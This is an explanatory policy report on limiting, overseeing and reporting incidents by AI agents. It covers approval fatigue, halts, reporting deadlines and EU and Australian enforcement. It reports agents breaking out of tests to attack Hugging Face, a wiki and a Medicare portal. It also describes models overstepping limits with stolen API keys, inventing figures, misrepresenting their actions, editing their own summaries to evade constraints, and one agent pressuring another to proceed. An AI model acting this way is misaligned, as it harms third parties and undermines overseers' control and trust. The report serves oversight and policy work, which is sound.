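Some evidence also supports automatic pauses. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an exchange's software stopped trading in a major American share index future for five seconds. The investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the price then began to recover. But many individual shares and funds kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, some for as little as a cent.

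These cases support the conclusion that a working limit can make an accident much smaller. But a rule that requires limits doesn't guarantee that they work. Knight Capital's disconnected limit failed about a year after the SEC's rule took effect. The cases are also single events, so they don't show that the rules made accidents rarer. Comparing accidents before and after the rules would be difficult, because trading changed in many other ways and firms seldom publicise the orders their controls block.

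Trading is also easier to limit than most of what AI agents do. Every order has a price and a quantity and passes through a gate that the broker controls. An agent's emails, file changes and bookings have no common unit for setting a limit, and some of them may bypass the gate. Trades can also be easier to reverse, since exchanges can cancel those made at clearly mistaken prices, while an email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it.

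### How well do people catch mistakes when they approve each step?

An agent should wait for human approval before some serious actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for high-impact or sensitive ones. If nobody answers, the action doesn't go ahead, so the requirement still limits the agent while the overseer is asleep. Requiring approval causes delays, and the protection depends on whether the person who eventually answers reviews the request carefully.

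People seem to give up approving each step as they get used to an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run about 750 sessions. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving everything to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is sensible for writing software, but it doesn't help much when a harmful step takes two seconds and is over before anyone can interrupt it.

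Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This may be because most requests are harmless. How often users approve harmful requests is more important, and the approval rate doesn't measure that.

Someone who approves an agent's requests all day is looking for a problem that almost never appears, and research on other kinds of checking suggests that they may miss it when it does. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

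People also tend to accept what a computer suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise didn't remove the problem. The exact rates won't apply to approving a booking, which is a different task.

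Reed and colleagues also see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp an AI system's proposals, and leave it to regulated firms to prevent this through training and procedures. Asking people to approve fewer actions would probably help more. If the freight agent takes 1,000 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each, she needs more than eight hours. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied on its commercial platform appeared irreversible. At that rate, an employee who reviewed only irreversible actions would have eight requests a day and could spend several minutes on each.

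The person approving a model's request should see the actual command and the system it would affect, taken from the server's record. A model that misrepresents its actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, may also misrepresent them when it requests approval.

The approval must come through a channel that no agent can use. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on.

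The AISI incident is evidence that human review can work. The project's maintainer refused the harmful code despite pressure from several invented people, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Both could examine the code themselves, and neither had a long queue of requests to approve. But AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

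### How limits fail

The simplest way a limit can fail is by being too loose. A cap set for the busiest day of the year leaves a lot of room for harm on every other day, and more if staff raise the cap whenever it blocks a job. A cap also does little against slow harm. The research agent in the earlier example copied ten files a day and would never have reached a cap of 200. If a single action could do serious damage, the developer has to block that action completely.

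Mistakes in test environments can make agents more likely to push against their limits. AISI's faulty prompts are one example. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Tests should therefore give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

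A halt also can't undo what has already happened. After AISI stopped its agents, it had to work with GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Cleaning up is part of stopping the harm, because another agent may find and use whatever remains. Staff can only clean up if they have a record of every account the agent opened and every file it placed elsewhere.

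Stopping an agent can do damage. If an engineer stops the freight agent after it has cancelled forty old bookings but before it has made the new ones, forty containers have no ship. China had a related problem in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that ended the day's share trading after a 7% fall. The rule stopped the market twice in its first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it, conceding that the prospect of a halt may have encouraged investors to sell. For each agent, staff should decide beforehand which half-finished jobs someone must complete by hand. An agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers should stop at once, but a person may then need to check that the hospital's systems still work.

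Finally, limits make a product slower and less persistent, which gives companies a reason to relax them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it had shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. There is no public evidence that OpenAI loosened its limits for this release, and it had already given up an October launch for safety reasons. Limits can also become outdated without competition. AISI, which sells nothing, admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

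Brokers faced similar pressure before 2010. Checking orders took time, so a broker that skipped the checks could attract the fastest traders. The research firm Aite Group estimated that unchecked orders made up 38% of American share trading in 2009. The SEC's rule removed the advantage of skipping checks by requiring every broker to do them.

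## When must a developer report an incident, and to whom?

When an AI agent gets past its limits and breaks into someone else's computer, its developer may be the only party that knows. Most of the rules on whether the developer must tell anyone are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no American federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent's break-in.

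A reporting rule has to specify which events count as incidents, what starts the reporting period, how long that period lasts and who receives the report. Even a deadline of 24 or 72 hours can have little effect, depending on the other three choices.

### What starts the clock

Suppose a rule gives the developer of the freight agent 72 hours to report an incident, and this time the port notices nothing. The agent moves the first booking at 2 a.m. on a Monday. A monitoring program flags the run, and an engineer reads the flag on Thursday. Two weeks later, the company's lawyers decide that it was an incident. The report is due three days after the agent's action if the 72 hours start with the action, six days after it if they start when the engineer reads the flag, and 20 days after it if they start with the lawyers' decision.

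Most current rules count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. OpenAI had a written record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after its agent got into the portal. Counted from that date, a 15-day deadline would have expired up to 69 days after the break-in, and a 24-hour deadline up to 55 days after. Finding the breach within a day could have made the report due more than seven weeks earlier, compared with two weeks earlier from cutting the deadline from 15 days to one.

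Lawmakers start the clock when a developer learns of an incident, because nobody can report what they don't know. But this gives developers a reason not to look, since one that never searches its logs never starts the clock. A law could instead require regular searches. If OpenAI had been required to check the logs of its test agents within 14 days of each run and report what it found within three more days, its notice would have reached Australia by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Such searches would take a lot of computing power and can miss things, but requiring them would at least limit the longest part of the delay.

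A reporting rule also has to define when a company is aware of an incident, because a company can suspect a break-in for weeks before it is sure. European data protection guidelines treat a company as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. When an attack disrupts critical infrastructure, the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires a developer to report within two days even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). This lower threshold makes it harder to justify a long investigation before the first report.

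### The rules side by side

| Rule | What counts | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | No set starting point | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities (host authorities, for an American developer) |
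| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same host authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has killed or injured someone | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (home authority); in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
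| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (an authority in the home country) |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework, 16 September 2026 | Behaviour at odds with a model's goals, instructions or safety constraints, if OpenAI thinks it worth publishing | An employee flags a case and OpenAI assigns it to a track | 6 business days if ready to publish, 12 after a minor investigation, no target for complex cases | The public; possibly the affected party |

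The EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents but doesn't set a deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and OpenAI has signed all of it. After the first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

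California's definition is much narrower than its name suggests. SB 53 covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident counts without injury or damage only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

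An agent that secretly weakens the monitor watching it comes closest to that last description. Even then, the developer could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not grown. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent break-in so far has clearly met the American definition. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline.

None of these laws requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, or a government elsewhere. If the freight agent's developer reported the changed bookings to California, it would meet its duty there without contacting anyone in Rotterdam.

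### Why the Hugging Face attack was reportable in the EU

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

Under the Act's list of harms alone, the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents might not count as a serious incident. Nobody died, no power station stopped, and the damage to property may not have been serious. DLA Piper (2025) also notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The Code, which OpenAI had signed, explicitly includes such breaches.

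The case for a duty to report is therefore fairly strong when a developer has signed the Code and its agents carry out a large attack. It is weaker if the developer hasn't signed, or if a single agent breaks into a small firm's server and does little there. The developer might reasonably claim that such a breach was not "serious", and the affected firm might never learn that there had been a question of whether to report it.

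Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers of Hugging Face. It went public by 23 July, so the Commission heard within the Code's five-day limit. The AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

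A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a less prominent incident, known as "RubyGems" after a library of code for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

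How a company first classifies an incident can also determine whether anyone reports it in time. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which it had established procedures. It saw the takeover of the German wiki as more like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Researchers usually collect findings and publish them once they understand them, which can take months.

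OpenAI eventually filed an EU incident report on the wiki takeover. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew of the takeover weeks before it became public. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI probably missed the five-day deadline, unless it filed earlier than anyone has disclosed. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

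### What OpenAI's own framework adds

OpenAI said at the time of the wiki disclosure that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed one, the Code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour.

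Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets for each track.

The framework covers much more than the laws do. In one of the six reports, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (codes that give software access to a service) and used them without authorisation. When that failed too, it invented the figures. In another, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Neither case would come close to meeting the American definition, but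 both are useful warnings for anyone who runs similar agents.

OpenAI also plans to publish before it has finished investigating or fixed the problem. This improves on its earlier practice of often waiting until it had several cases for one report. But the targets depend on someone noticing the behaviour first. One of the first six cases took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, roughly 11 months before the public heard about it. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months. Both dates could be right if the company found the October case long after it happened.

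OpenAI aims to publish simpler cases within six or 12 business days, but it has no target for complex ones, such as a break-in at a hospital. The complex group is mainly for cases that involve third parties, and OpenAI says it would have included the Hugging Face attack, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A break-in takes longer to investigate, but its victim also has a greater need for early warning. The framework mainly covers publication, so OpenAI could still notify a victim privately long before publishing anything.

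### Was a report due in the Medicare case?

Under California's SB 53, no report was due. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, 15 days after the written record. The law allows that office to pass reports on to state bodies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

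New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would probably have excluded the breach too. If the breach had qualified and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the developer would have had to report it to the state's new office by 15 August.

Whether EU rules required a report is more debatable. OpenAI had signed the Code, and its agent had broken into a government server. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by 17 August. But the portal held only aggregate statistics, and the effects were in Australia. The agent was also still in testing, and EU lawmakers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act covers that phase, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports. On balance, OpenAI probably did not have to report. In any case, a report to the AI Office would not have notified the Australian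 government.

OpenAI adopted its own framework six days after it emailed Services Australia. If the framework had existed in August, the breach would presumably have been classed as complex, a category with no target date for publication. If it had been classed as minor, it would have been public by 28 August, 12 business days after the written record.

So no rule in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded in the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech summary of a Reuters report. The three legal deadlines were short enough that, had they applied, all would have expired at least two weeks before the email of 10 September. Australia was left out because of the rules' definitions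 and whom they require developers to notify.

### Verify first, or tell at once?

OpenAI at first chose to verify information before giving notice, but by the time of the Australian inquiry it favoured giving early notice with partial information. Information Age reported that Jason Kwon blamed the earlier choice on "the novelty of this situation".

Singapore has asked for more than OpenAI has promised. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later Chris Lehane replied for OpenAI, promising to give notice once the company is confident. He added that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline, according to The Straits Times.

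Lehane also argued that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from the company, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He thinks governments should set their own deadlines within a common set of standards, similar to those for reporting software vulnerabilities.

He is probably right that preferences differ, but a government that wants analysis can get it in a second report. The Code already works this way, with a first report, regular updates and a final account. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also let a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If a government doesn't want unverified warnings, it can tell developers in advance.

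The comparison with software vulnerabilities is less helpful, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's website has usually done no harm and can take time to describe it properly. But OpenAI's agent had already exploited the flaw. According to the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it generally follows the recipient's procedure for such reports, and its preferred channels include security mailboxes. The Medicare notice followed that pattern. So a developer needs a separate procedure for reporting flaws that its own agents have exploited.

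### What early reports cost

False alarms are the most obvious drawback. In the earlier monitoring example, a second program reduced a month's alarms to about 1,086, of which 86 were real. Suppose all 1,086 concerned outside organisations and the developer reported each one immediately to a single regulator. If each report took two hours to handle, the regulator would need about 16 full-time staff for that developer alone. The EU's AI Office employs around 125 people for all of its work.

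The same alarms would burden each affected organisation much less, because it would receive only the notices about its own systems. The developer can also remove most of the false alarms itself, with the 180 hours of review in the earlier example. A rule could allow perhaps a day for this first check and still prohibit taking 29 days, as OpenAI did. If the reviewer can't tell whether the agent had permission, asking the system's owner is often the quickest way to find out.

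A false notice can harm its recipient even if it goes to no one else. An agency that hears of a possible break-in may close a public website for a day while it investigates. Staff who receive too many false warnings would start to treat the next one as routine. Services Australia already received hoaxes in its mailbox.

Early reports can also expose weaknesses. The owner needs to know exactly how the agent got in, but a criminal who obtained the report could use the same route before the owner closed it. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a home government might want to keep the method for its own spies. The developer can give the technical details to the owner alone, tell other authorities only which organisation was affected and how badly, and inform the public once the owner has fixed the weakness. By default, OpenAI avoids posting the vulnerabilities it finds on public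 trackers, and it lets affected organisations decide whether to be named.

Companies also worry that regulators or courts will use an early report against them, particularly if it turns out to be wrong. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but regulators or courts could still use the facts in the report.

### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require "frontier AI" companies, those with the most advanced models, to notify it of incidents "rapidly" if they want to operate in the country. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

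The announcement leaves most of the four choices open. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the unsettled questions what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, and which companies the law will cover. There is no draft text or start date. The announcement settles only that reports go to the Australian government, though that alone would fill the largest gap in the Medicare case.

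The government's review of the Medicare breach gives some idea of the likely scope. It proposed time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, and the legal protection would extend to companies that report vulnerabilities and near misses. A near miss could include the agents' failed attempts to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which none of the laws in the table would clearly cover. A British parliamentary committee has also called the lack of compulsory reporting for incidents and near misses a critical weakness, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

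Australia's "limited use" rules already protect some of the information that companies share about cyberattacks. Agencies may use that information only for certain purposes, such as helping the victim. In October, a parliamentary committee advised the Prime Minister to extend this protection to AI companies that voluntarily disclose unauthorised activity. The government accepted the review's similar recommendation to explore the idea, but didn't mention it when announcing the new law.

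Without legal protection for what it reports, a developer that fears prosecution may report less, or have lawyers edit every sentence first. But if the protection is too broad, a company could confess early to avoid the consequences of serious negligence. When Australia introduced its current rules in 2024, the law firm Ashurst warned that they wouldn't necessarily prevent criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill*. A sensible rule for AI might protect what the company writes in its first notice but not the underlying logs, which investigators could still demand.

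The same 2024 legislation gives companies that pay a ransom to hackers 72 hours to report it. If Australia had set the same deadline for AI incidents, counted from when the developer became aware, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August. That is 26 days before it sent its email, but still 57 days after the agent got in.

### What a usable notice contains

The Medicare email contained much useful information, but it opened by describing a security vulnerability and said that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", according to Information Age. Someone sorting through a mailbox of tips could easily mistake that for an ordinary bug report. The email would have been harder to put off until the next day if it had said, "Our AI system broke into your server on 19 June."

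The first notice should let the recipient act before the investigation is complete. The freight agent changed 400 bookings before the developer halted it at 10 a.m. At 11 a.m., the developer might send the port operator this notice:

| Part of the notice | Freight example |
|---|---|
| Named contact | The manager in charge of the incident, with her direct number and the name of whoever relieves her |
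| Channel | A phone line that the developer staffs day and night, with a written copy by email |
| What happened | Our AI agent changed about 400 bookings without permission between 2 a.m. and 10 a.m. today, Rotterdam time |
| Systems affected | Your booking system; the account and internet addresses the agent used are attached |
| Current state | We have halted the agent and cancelled its access key; the bookings are still wrong |
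| What is unknown | Whether the agent copied customer data, and whether other agents used the same flaw |
| What to do now | Keep all logs since midnight and check today's departures first |
| Next update | 4 p.m. today, even if we have learned nothing new |

The "unknown" line prevents a common misunderstanding. "We found no evidence that the agent copied data" can mean that the company searched thoroughly or that it has barely started, so the notice should say which logs staff have checked. A fixed time for the next update also saves the port from calling every half hour, and makes it obvious if the developer stops sending updates.

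The legal forms require more than this. The Code requires the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and the root cause. The root cause belongs in a later report, because a developer can rarely give it on the first day and requiring it then would encourage guessing or delay.

Someone at the developer should keep calling until a person at the receiving organisation confirms that they have read the notice. If OpenAI had done this on 10 September, it would have found out within hours that nobody at Services Australia had opened its email. The recipient also has to be reachable. If a port or government agency publishes only a mailbox that its staff check once a day, it may not learn of a night-time break-in until the next day.

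## What can authorities do where the system acts but the developer is foreign?

When the port operator in Rotterdam passes the developer's notice to the Dutch authorities, they will want to know whether the agent has been in other ports' systems and how to keep it from coming back. That same morning, they can order the freight firm, which is Dutch, to cancel the logins it gave the agent. The developer is harder to reach because its engineers and logs are in California. If this had been an internal test agent with no customer, as in the Medicare case, the authorities would have had nobody local to give orders to.

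The table lists the tools a host authority may have against a foreign developer, from mildest to strongest. Few countries have all of them.

| Tool | What it needs from the developer | If the developer has no local staff or assets |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | A complete and honest answer | The developer can ignore the letter |
| Require a local representative | An appointment, usually before sales begin | The authority gains an address, but perhaps nobody with power or money |
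| Evaluate the model | Access to the model | The authority can test only what is on public sale or free to download |
| Order changes | Engineers who carry them out | The order works if the developer wants to keep its local customers |
| Fine | Money | Courts in the developer's home country will usually not collect it |
| Block access | Nothing, since local internet providers can do it | The block stops a local service, but not an agent that breaks in from abroad |
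| Prosecute | A defendant and evidence | The authority must ask the home country for both |

Apart from a block, these tools work best when the developer has something to lose in the country, which usually means customers.

### The EU's hold on foreign developers

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties the rules for general-purpose models to the EU market. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Where a model does harm matters less, so if an American developer with no European customers released an agent that harmed a German website, these rules probably would not apply, though German criminal law might.

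Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a model. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaching its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Such a resignation would be a useful warning, but the representative may never see an agent's logs and can't halt the agent.

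South Korea has a similar rule in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic agent if it has at least one trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. The law treats the agent's violations of its duties as the company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company with total revenue of one trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

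Appointing a local agent can also be a formality. South Korea tightened the equivalent rule in its privacy law in 2025, after complaints that foreign companies had named agents that existed mostly on paper. A foreign company with a Korean subsidiary must now normally name that subsidiary as its agent. During an incident at night, a phone number for the developer's duty engineer would be more useful to a host authority than the address of a local law firm.

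### Questions, tests and orders

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information from a developer. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, each request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, and can demand access to the model and its source code to do so.

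Before these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how Anthropic declined to discuss the risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

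The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, but it has few people to use them. Fewer than a third of its AI Office's staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An evaluation shows how a model behaves in tests, but to find out what an agent did in a port's booking system one night, the office would need the developer's logs.

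Accounts differ on whether the Commission can take a model off the market. etailment reports that it can in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't, and that "the height" of its powers is to impose fines. Officially, the Commission "may request providers to" restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). So the Commission can demand a withdrawal, but the developer has to carry it out, and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

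Article 101 caps that fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation. This matters for incidents involving AI agents because proving that a company failed to answer a request can be much easier than proving that it managed a risk badly.

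If a Dutch software company had made the freight firm's booking tool, the national authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model inside it. The software company could file a formal complaint about the developer under Article 89. Only businesses that build on the model have that right, so the port operator, which suffered the damage, doesn't have it.

### The first four months of enforcement

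On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up the summer's incidents more formally, according to The Indian Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Some press reports mentioned only the figure of more than 30, which made the inquiry into agents look broader than it was.

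On 9 October, the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific experts about models that had escaped control, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

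On Friday 6 November the office sent the two companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. A few days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies report incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture. She said it had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

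Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know themselves what their agents are doing. That limits what any request for information can produce.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, while Virkkunen dates the specific questions to November. Both may be right, since KultureGeek counts two requests to each company.

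Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding. That pace would be fast for a competition or privacy case, but it is useless for stopping an agent that is still running. If the freight agent had kept changing 50 bookings an hour during the 18 days between the November questions and the replies, it would have changed 21,600 bookings.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

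The planned proceedings could fail because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer puts it on the market, and most of the incidents happened in tests. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

The developers' argument follows the text closely. A model reaches the EU market when someone supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI had not supplied the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack to customers anywhere. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes a closed test doesn't fit that definition well. A court may hesitate to approve a fine of hundreds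 of millions of euros when the company could reasonably have thought the law didn't apply.

The Commission has given two different answers. In September it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October an official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court cases.

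Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. He has a point, since it makes no difference to the people whose systems an agent enters whether the model was on sale. But the official's reading is awkward, because a developer has to do much of what the Act requires, such as assessing risks and documenting tests, before anything goes wrong. If the Act starts to apply only when an agent escapes, the developer should already have done months of work by then.

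A narrower argument avoids this. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in the EU. Bloomberg's sources seem to make this argument when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that Article 55 covers the models they sell, and that an unreleased prototype is a different model.

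*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways Article 2 might cover models that a company uses only internally, and the exceptions that might prevent this. One of the Act's recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, can be used to argue both for and against coverage. It excludes purely internal use, but only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights.

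Anthropic may be in a weaker position than OpenAI, because one of the models involved in its three break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7, became a commercial product. If Opus 4.7 broke into anything after its release, the exemption for testing before release would not cover that break-in.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for good. Its final judgment on the Commission's 2017 fine against Google, for favouring its own shopping service, came seven years after the fine. An amendment might be quicker, but would apply only to future incidents.

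### Clearview AI and the fines that regulators could not collect

Even if a fine survives in court, the regulator still has to collect it. Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police a face recognition service built on billions of photographs it copied from the internet. In 2022 the privacy regulators of Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown it had obeyed the earlier order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that regulators had found no way to enforce the fines.

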